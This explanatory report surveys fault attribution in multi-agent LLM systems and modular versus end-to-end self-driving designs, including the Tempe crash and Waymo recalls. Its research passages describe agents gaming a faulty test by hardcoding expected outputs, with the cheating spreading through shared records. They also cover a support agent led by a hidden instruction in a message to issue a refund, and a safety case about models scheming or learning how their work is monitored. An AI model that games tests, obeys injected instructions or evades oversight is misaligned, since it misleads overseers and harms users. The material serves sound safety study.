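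Loosening the coupling between AI agents would mean restricting what they can tell one another. For example, the company could let its archive agent answer the mail agent only with "yes" or "no". Each answer could then reveal at most one bit about the files, so the mail agent would need about a thousand answers to reconstruct 125 characters of ordinary computer text. But the archive agent could no longer supply the summaries that made it useful.

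## Experiments on finding and containing faults in agent teams

Selfridge expected a machine made of separate parts to be easier to modify, and Parnas expected programmers to be able to change one module without changing the rest. Both benefits depend on knowing which part to change. In a team of AI agents, that can mean reading dozens of messages to find which agent went wrong and when. Researchers have measured how often models can do this and how far one agent's bad behaviour spreads through a team.

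### What goes wrong

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular systems for running agent teams. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories. Design failures include ignoring the task's instructions and repeating completed steps. Coordination failures include guessing what an ambiguous request means instead of asking another agent. Checking failures include stopping too early and approving incorrect work.

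Repeated steps accounted for 15.7% of the failures, and ignored instructions for 11.8%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same 14 failure types, puts coordination failures at 32.3%. But its figures for design failures are identical to those of Cemri and colleagues, so it may be restating their results.

A single agent can also repeat itself, ignore instructions or stop too early, so many of these failures don't require a team. Some of the failures were also fairly easy to reduce. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that Cemri's team got a 15.6% improvement by adding a check on whether the result met the task's overall goal.

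Different failures occur when the agents keep their own records and work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some of Cemri's types, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, don't arise in such teams because they depend on a shared process. Other failures are new, and whether an act counts as a fault depends on whose interests the agent serves. For example, when two agents negotiate the price of a used car, the buyer's agent may not mention the most that the buyer would pay. Someone judging the pair as one team might count this as withholding information, but it is what the buyer wants.

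### The decisive error

An engineer first has to notice that something went wrong, and *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, reports that failed runs often finish without any error message. The engineer then has to find the mistake that mattered. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this as the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task:

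t* = the smallest t such that correcting step t turns failure into success

Suppose someone asks a team of agents for the cheapest flight to Rome in May. At step 2, the search agent looks up March instead. At step 4, another agent gets the exchange rate wrong for one of the flights. At step 6, the orchestrator reports the March price. Correcting step 4 wouldn't have helped, because that flight was too expensive anyway. Correcting step 2 would have made the task succeed, and so would correcting step 6 if the orchestrator had noticed the wrong month and ordered a new search. Step 2 came before step 6, so the decisive error belongs to the search agent.

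If checking the dates was the orchestrator's job, then under the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* the fault would be at step 6 instead, because the team could still have recovered until then. Two engineers could therefore fully understand the same run and still blame different agents.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 agent systems and had three experts find the decisive error in each. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The team then had GPT-4o look for the same errors in the records of the failures. It was best at naming the right agent when it read the whole record at once, and did so in 53.5% of cases. It was best at finding the right step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, and did so in 14.2% of cases. On the longest records, which had 93 to 130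 steps, it almost never found the right step.

These methods were more useful for spotting patterns. In the one system with enough failures to compare agents, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. That result could help an engineer decide which agent to improve first, but it couldn't establish who is responsible for a particular accident.

### Whether a team is easier to debug

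The records that Zhang and colleagues used contained what each agent wrote but not what it had received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* covers 220 new failures and includes the agents' inputs, along with details of how each system was set up. With the full records and the task's correct answer or test results, a model correctly identified the agent at fault in 65.9% of cases and the faulty step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and set-up details, the figures fell to 54% and 17%.

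An engineer who wants to trace faults in a modular system has to record what goes into each part as well as what comes out, because a bad output can have different causes. If an agent books a hotel in the wrong city, it may have misread its instructions, or the orchestrator may have sent the wrong city. The engineer can't tell which happened from a log of the agent's own messages.

The same experiment allows a rough comparison between teams and a single agent. Two of its three systems were teams, and the third was a single agent with separate modules for planning and using tools. For the single agent, a correct answer meant naming the right module.

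| System | Tasks | Failures | Right agent or module | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team assembled for each task | Research and web questions | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Team with fixed roles | Research and web questions | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| Single agent with modules | Repairing software | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% |

The results are very similar, but they don't show that teams and single agents are equally easy to debug. A failed software repair leaves different clues from a wrong answer to a research question, so an easier task for one design could hide an advantage of the other. The single agent's figures come from only 44 failures, so they could easily be off by ten percentage points. A better test would give the same tasks to a team and a single agent running the same model, then measure how long engineers take to repair each system.

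In the team with fixed roles, the model found the right step in 52% of failures that began late in the run but only 8% of those that began early. A bad plan can look reasonable until several other agents have acted on it. Dividing the work doesn't remove this problem, because the agents have to pass the plan to one another to do their jobs.

### Better methods and better models

In May 2026, Qi, Ma and colleagues concluded in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that the ability to build agent teams had far outpaced the tools for understanding why those teams fail. The tools had improved considerably by October.

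*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts where the failure becomes visible and works backward through the information each step used. It then works forward to separate the steps that introduced an error from those that only passed it on. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating the same thing without progress, much as Minsky's B-brain was supposed to. Finally, a model judges which of up to four suspect steps, if corrected, would have saved the task.

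Newer models do about as well without any of this. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic a simple prompt. The table compares the best results on the failures that Zhang and colleagues collected:

| | Right agent, short records | Right step, short records | Right agent, long records | Right step, long records |
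|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Best of three methods with GPT-4o (2025) | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, also with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Best of five newer models, simple prompt | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The last row is less certain than it looks. Judging by its percentages, Zheng and colleagues tested only 63 short records and 28 long ones, about half of the full set, so the 39.3% on long records is 11 out of 28. The row also reports only whichever model happened to do best in each column. Even so, both 2026 rows are far above the previous year's results. An engineer can now expect a model to name the right agent most of the time, and the right step perhaps half the time if the record is short.

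On the short records, Liao and colleagues' method found the right step in 50.0% of cases when it searched for loops and 33.3% when it didn't. On the long records, removing the search lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. A monitor that checks for repetition therefore seems worth having, as Minsky thought, but it misses most of what goes wrong in longer projects.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to pick out the decisive step using smaller models. For one Qwen model with seven billion weights, the probe was right on 47.6% of the short records, while the model's own answers were right on at most 14.3%. The team concludes that such models hold information about failures that they don't express. That may be so, but the probe also learned from labelled examples. If decisive errors tend to occur at certain points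 in a run, the probe could have learned those points without using any information the model held about the mistake.

### Failures with more than one cause

Blaming a single step can be inaccurate when two mistakes together cause a failure. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tries to measure each step's contribution by rerunning that step.

Shah's main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund does the damage, but the agent decided on it one step earlier. To find that step, Shah's program restores the situation at each point in the run, lets the agent decide again several times, and counts how often the run still ends badly. Repeating an early step also repeats everything after it, so an irrelevant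 early step can seem important. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference.

Joint mistakes require a different calculation. Suppose a shop overpays only if one agent reports the wrong refund limit and a second agent fails to notice. If each agent makes its mistake in 30% of repeated runs, independently of the other, both mistakes occur together in 9% of runs. Both occurred in the run that failed, so together they raised the chance of failure from 9% to 100%, or by 91 percentage points.

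Repeating only the first agent's step, while keeping the second agent's mistake, lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 30%. That suggests the first agent is responsible for 70 points. The same test gives the second agent 70 points too, for a total of 140, which is more than there is to share. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging over the two orders in which the mistakes could be added:

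share of each agent = ½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1.00 − 0.30)] = 0.455

Each agent gets half of the 91 points. Zhang and colleagues' rule would assign all the blame to the first agent, because correcting either mistake would have made the task succeed and the first agent made its mistake earlier.

In a simulated case of this kind, Shah's program gave the two responsible steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step a score of about zero. The program has passed only simulated tests with known causes, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects. An engineer can't safely repeat a step fifty times if it emails a customer.

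This method works equally well on the steps of a single agent or a team. It needs a record detailed enough to restore each step. Engineers can build such a record into either design, though with a team they have to collect every agent's records.

### Splitting a question into separate contexts

Supporters of factored cognition expected small, separate questions to make an AI system's reasoning easier to check. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this idea on an early Claude model with 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

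One question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The model can reason through the whole question at once, or it can first split it into smaller questions about how many members each band had. It can answer these in the same context as the original question, or each in a separate context that contains only the smaller question. Using separate contexts is a form of encapsulation.

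The researchers tested whether the written reasoning was faithful in two main ways. They inserted mistakes into the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on what it had written. They also added misleading features to the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

| | One piece of reasoning | Smaller questions, same context | Smaller questions, separate contexts |
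|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after mistakes were inserted | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy with misleading features | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Splitting the question without separating the contexts made the final answer depend much more on the written steps, but misleading suggestions lowered accuracy more than they did with ordinary reasoning. Separating the contexts protected the model from these suggestions, because a model that sees only "How many members did Guster have?" can't be swayed by an answer the user suggested for the original question.

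This lowered accuracy by about four points. Subramanian and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they restricted the information available to the modules in their networks. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because an answer that really depends on the written steps also inherits any mistakes in them.

The experiment supports one claim in the case for factored cognition, that separate contexts can make written reasoning a better guide to the answer. It didn't test whether people reading the smaller answers catch more errors. The model is also very old now and wasn't trained with the kind of reinforcement learning that produces today's long written reasoning.

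### Agents that don't use words

Agents don't have to communicate in writing. One model can pass its internal lists of numbers directly to another, which avoids some of the loss involved in putting everything into words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, each piece it writes can convey at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits

A list of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Much of that capacity may hold nothing useful, but an agent that receives the list doesn't have to reconstruct another agent's work from a summary.

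An overseer would lose the team's readable messages. Someone who intercepted the lists would be like Minsky's outsider, who can record which wires are active without knowing what the signals mean. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, hiding the agents' inputs and set-up nearly halved the chance of finding the right step, which gives a rough idea of how much harder it would be to find faults. The checking model in that test could still read everything the agents wrote, so losing the messages altogether would probably be worse.

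Probes like those of Zheng and colleagues might recover some of the missing information, but an overseer has to train each probe to detect something specific. An overseer reading written messages can notice a problem that nobody thought to look for.

### How cheating spreads

Readable messages can also spread a fault. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Their instructions forbade code that treated the test's inputs as a special case. An agent could act honestly, by submitting a correct program that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned whatever the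 test expected.

In most of the experiments, the agents ran a model called GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read a shared record of one another's programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An engineer who tested these agents one at a time would have found them fairly honest. Their weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same, so the difference in behavior came from what they read.

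Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect:

| What the agents saw in the record | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| The same, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may work as permission, which would explain why labels made such a difference. Vaid also points out that the cheat itself shows agents a method that passes the test, which explains why they copied rejected cheats too. A team might do better to remove rejected cheats from the record, but Vaid didn't test this.

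The results varied a lot between models. Among agents running GPT-4.1, 9% cheated without an example to copy and 86% did so when they could see one accepted cheat. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So choosing a different model could prevent cheating from spreading through a team, at least on these problems.

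Cheating also started without teams. In one experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests. Single agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that didn't receive it cheated in 4 of 68. Agents also copied an accepted cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier work, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. A single agent with a long memory could therefore develop much the same habit, though a team adds more ways for one agent's cheat to reach others.

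To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

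Vaid didn't assign cheating neighbours at random, since an agent's neighbours could start cheating during the run. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, though it supports the same conclusion. How far cheating spread also depended heavily on the problem. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Warnings reduced the cheating. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat than afterwards. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% if it contained an accepted one. Repeating the warning also helped. In one experiment with unlabelled records, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater and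 no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

The most encouraging result for modular designs came from replacing the agent between problems. After agents had seen a cheat accepted, the work moved to a new problem with an empty record. When the same agents continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. The notes were a narrow enough interface to keep most of the tendency to cheat from passing to the next agent.

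All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is therefore unclear how often an outbreak would start in a company's own agent team, or whether other kinds of misconduct would spread as easily.

### Updates that are safe one at a time

Cheating spreads because agents imitate one another, but parts can also produce a fault together even when each works correctly on its own. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such faults inside single agents. An agent's harness is the software around its language model, including its memory, standing instructions and tools. Some agents now update these parts themselves as they gain experience.

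Suppose a company's rule lets everyone in an authorised group use its listed bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group while the list is empty. Another adds an account to the list while Bob is outside the group. Each update is safe by itself, but an agent that applied both would give Bob access to the account. Spera's theorem allows for this kind of failure, and the experiment measured how often it happens.

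For each pair of updates, the researchers tested the agent with neither, with each one alone, and with both. They kept only the pairs for which the agent was safe in the first three tests and could still do its job with either update alone. They counted a new violation with both updates as a failure of the combination only if the record of the run also indicated that the combination was the cause.

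| Set of tests | Pairs that passed separately | Unsafe together | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

They also found 18 cases in which three updates were unsafe together although every pair of them was safe. Nobody had designed any of the updates to cause harm.

The shares differ too much to support a general estimate, and the second is based on only 11 pairs. Chance might also explain some of the failures in the last row. If an agent misbehaved at random in 1% of runs, about 1% of the pairs that passed the first three trials would fail the fourth, whatever the updates contained. The researchers' check of each run's record makes this explanation less likely. The rate on AgentDojo is too high to be explained by chance, so testing each update separately isn't enough there.

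Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If an agent has n saved items in each of three parts, the number of combinations that draw on at least two parts is

3n² + n³

With 20 items in each part, there are 9,200 combinations, and one more item adds 440. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that lists the combinations that might interact and checks one only when the agent is about to act on everything in it at once. The monitor reduced failures on the three sets of tests from 22, 2 and 19 to 2, 0 and 1. It checked 20% to 34% of the agent's actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action.

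The monitor's list comes partly from past runs and partly from a language model's judgment about which items could interact, so it can still miss a dangerous combination.

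## Modular and unified systems in real use

Companies built self-driving cars from separate modules long before anyone assembled teams of language models, and some have since replaced the modules with a single network. Cars therefore have the longest record of both designs in public use, including a fatal crash that federal investigators reconstructed step by step.

### From camera to steering

The traditional design is a pipeline. A perception module turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, such as "bicycle, 30 metres ahead". A prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planning module chooses a path that avoids them. If s stands for the sensor readings, then

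steering and braking = plan(predict(perceive(s)))

Engineers decide what passes from one module to the next, so they can read it. An end-to-end system replaces the whole pipeline with one network N:

steering and braking = N(s)

Training a single network adjusts all of its weights together so that the car drives better. Suppose a plastic bag blows across the road. If a modular pipeline has no label for bags, its planner may receive "unknown object" and brake hard. A single network can learn that things that move like bags are harmless without having a label for them, but if it does brake for one, engineers have no label to check.

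Tesla once preferred modules because they were "so much easier to debug", says Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla abandoned them partly because its engineers found human judgment hard to write down as rules. In a post reproduced in qwagrox's *Introduction*, Elluswamy gives the example of a car that must choose between driving through a large puddle and entering the oncoming lane, which is visibly empty. He adds that the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined. The blogger qwagrox replies that a network trained to imitate drivers can learn the wrong lesson, such as braking whenever the car ahead shows its brake lights, even if there is no need to slow down.

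### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and Uber relied on an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

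| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
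| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors did their job. Radar detected the woman from about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash. But it predicted an object's path from its label and its previous positions, and whenever the label changed, it ignored those positions. It takes at least two positions to estimate a speed:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Each time the label changed, the system had only one recorded position for her, so it treated her as stationary. If it kept labelling her a vehicle or bicycle, it assumed she would follow her lane. It never predicted that she would keep walking across the road. At a typical pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person walks nearly 8 metres, or about two lanes, in 5.6 seconds.

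Labeling the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough either. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design did not account for jaywalkers. The system could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure the person's speed.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, it could not avoid the pedestrian without braking harder than its limits allowed. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. When that second ended, the system still didn't brake hard, because its design ruled out hard braking that could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

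The failure to predict her path probably mattered more than the one-second delay. The system also let braking build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation, a car that had started braking at once within that limit would still have hit her at 31 to 35 mph.

Uber had also set the car's factory-installed Volvo emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

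### What the division into parts revealed

Because the modules exchanged readable labels and predictions, investigators could find the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, and engineers could change it so that the software kept an object's history when its label changed. Uber also removed the one-second delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking soon afterwards. The software contained other changes, so the simulation can't show which mattered most.

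This is good evidence for Parnas's expectation that people can study and change a modular system one part at a time. If the car had run on a single network, investigators might have learned only that it failed to slow down. But the NTSB depended on Uber for the data, so the modular design helped only because the company had kept a detailed record and handed it over.

Dividing the system into modules didn't lead anyone to find the problem in time. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The company had no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing. Supervisors rarely reviewed videos of operators at work.

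The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, weak oversight by the state, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there as contributing factors. It also noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails.

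These findings don't settle who was legally responsible. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and a US statute bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) discusses the "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for cases where a human operator with little control takes the blame for an automated system. The Tempe crash fits this description only partly, since the operator could have prevented it. But Uber's main safeguard was the attention of a single operator, which it hardly checked.

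### How the designs have converged

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, once used many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turned green. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" and says that it becomes impossible to maintain at scale. Its present system has fewer and larger parts, which Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes:

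1. A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar readings to locate objects.
2. A slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, it can suggest another route.
3. A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to choose a path.
4. A separate validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

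Training adjusts the first three parts together. The parts pass one another learned lists of numbers, as layers do in a single network, but they also produce readable outputs such as objects and lanes. An engineer can therefore check whether the first part has detected a cyclist. But the decoder also receives the lists of numbers, so this check doesn't show that it used the readable entry for the cyclist. Similarly, the modules that Subramanian and colleagues studied often gave correct answers without doing the jobs their names suggested.

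Waymo also uses an AI "critic" to find bad driving, and argues that without a good one the driver would be "grading its own homework". Waymo builds the driver, the critic and the simulator from the same underlying model. A checker that resembles the system it checks tends to miss the same faults, so the critic may be less independent than that comparison suggests. The validation layer is a more promising safeguard because it is separate, but Waymo doesn't report in either post how often it catches mistakes.

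Wayve, a British company, defends the simpler design. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes replacing the pipeline with one end-to-end network. But Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI found no details of how this sub-system works, and suspects that Wayve and Tesla may be playing down how modular their systems are because investors like the idea of a single network.

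Waymo has an interest in arguing the opposite. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety standard at its operating scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo promotes would also favour the company because of its long head start in testing.

The companies disagree less than their slogans suggest. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo observes that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, and that a system trained this way can still have modules. Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that engineers already distinguish "monolithic" from "modular" end-to-end systems. The companies still disagree about how many parts a system should have, whether people should be able to read what passes between those parts, and whether a separate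 check should be able to overrule the network.

Safety records can't settle that dispute. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have, but its cars also use lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. When Wayve began offering rides through Uber in London, a licensed driver supervised each car from inside, according to IoT Insider. The companies also drive in different places, so a difference in crash rates could have many causes besides architecture. A fair test would give both designs the same sensors and training data and run them on the same streets.

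### Recalls and repeated faults

A recall of a self-driving car usually means changing its software. Waymo's recent recalls give some idea of how well its engineers can diagnose faults in a hybrid system:

| Reported | What the cars did | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then moved off too early | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Slowed down, then drove into standing water | 3,791 |
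| June 2026 | Entered closed freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Drove in closed freeway lanes, or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 |

The last figure is from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*; another report gives 3,871. The other descriptions come from filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator.

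Outsiders can infer a little from how the cars behaved. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, so they had presumably recognised it. Cars that slowed before driving into water may also have detected it. Both faults look more like bad decisions than bad perception, but the public can't check this. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on construction zones, lists the entire fifth-generation driving system as the component.

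Some of the faults were also hard to fix. Waymo said it had fully deployed its school-bus software by November 17, 2025, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported another violation on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the fix.

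That last fact is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose ten incidents occurred each month for three school months before the fix, and the fix halved the rate. The nine school months afterwards would still produce 45 incidents, compared with 30 before. Most incidents could therefore come after a partial fix, though none would come after a complete one.

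Problems with closed freeways also came back. The November recalls came within days after California decided to bar Waymo's cars from its freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo said it was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

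The hand-signal recall shows how little outsiders can learn from knowing what each module is for. In August 2026, Waymo cited a police officer's hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model helps the car interpret. By November, it was recalling cars that didn't stay stopped for such signals. The model may have misread the signals, the decoder may have given the model's output too little weight, or the validation layer may have had no rule for the situation. Waymo's engineers can probably tell which happened, but a passenger or a police officer can't.

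None of this proves that a hybrid is harder to repair than a single network. Waymo's cars have no human driver, so their mistakes are more likely to become public incidents than those of a supervised car, whose driver can correct a mistake before anyone outside the company hears about it.

### Agent teams in production

Developers of AI agents have had a similar argument about whether to use teams of agents. In June 2025, Anthropic described the system behind its research feature, in which a lead agent sends several others to search for different things at the same time. On Anthropic's internal test, the team did 90.2% better than a single agent. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, and this work is easy to divide by company.

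The team also used far more computing. Anthropic estimated that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. It also found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of web browsing. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the team's advantage came from dividing the work rather than from using more tokens.

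Users complained that the agents missed obvious information, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the agents had searched badly, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools. The engineers began recording each run in full, which let them diagnose why agents failed. Early versions also tended to choose websites written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources. People noticed this after Anthropic's automated tests had missed it.

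The same month, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against building such teams. In its example, one agent makes the background for a copy of the game *Flappy Bird* and another makes the bird. The first misunderstands its task and produces scenery in the style of *Super Mario*, and the second makes a bird that doesn't match. Neither agent can see the decisions the other has made. Cognition recommended using a single agent that keeps one continuous record of its work. Uber's car had failed for a related reason, because its record of the woman's earlier positions didn't reach the calculation that needed it.

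The two companies were mostly describing different work. Searches for board members hardly affect one another, while the parts of a game have to fit together, and Anthropic warned that less of the work in most coding can be done in parallel. Anthropic and OpenAI still now offer built-in teams of agents for coding, although in the Vals AI comparison these teams cost more than single agents and rarely made a clear difference to the score.

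Human review may become the tighter limit. At 400 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to check the 100,000-line compiler that Claude agents built. Reviewers of such projects have to rely heavily on automated tests, which miss mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

Both companies were also describing products they sold. Developers have little reason to publish accounts of teams they abandoned, and neither company reported how the same project would have gone with the other design. Readers can learn from these accounts what can go wrong, but not how often.

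### What a safety case covers

Before anyone can judge whether an AI system is safe, they have to decide what counts as the system. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns the danger that the model might secretly pursue goals its developers didn't intend:

1. To cause severe harm this way, the model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert.
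2. Tests indicate that it lacks at least one of them.
3. So it can't cause severe harm this way.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also the memory, tools, guardrails and other software around it. They warn that tools and accumulated context could affect what the deployed system can do. For example, a model tested alone might have no way of knowing how people monitor its work. After a month with a memory file and access to the company's code, it might have notes on which changes receive human review. The original test would still be accurate for the model alone, but it wouldn't apply to the agent the company was using. Spera's proof about combined abilities allows for this kind of change.

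The reviewers also challenge the first step by pointing to severe harm that needed no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of unintended orders and losses of more than $460 million. Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they show that one approved change can do great damage, but not that a model with hidden goals could get such a change approved.

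Barrett and colleagues had little contact with Google DeepMind and didn't know whether the company had used the safety case to make a decision or had only published it as research. If it was only research, their standards may be too demanding. But their question about what the safety case covers matters either way, because a conclusion about a model doesn't necessarily apply to an agent built from it.

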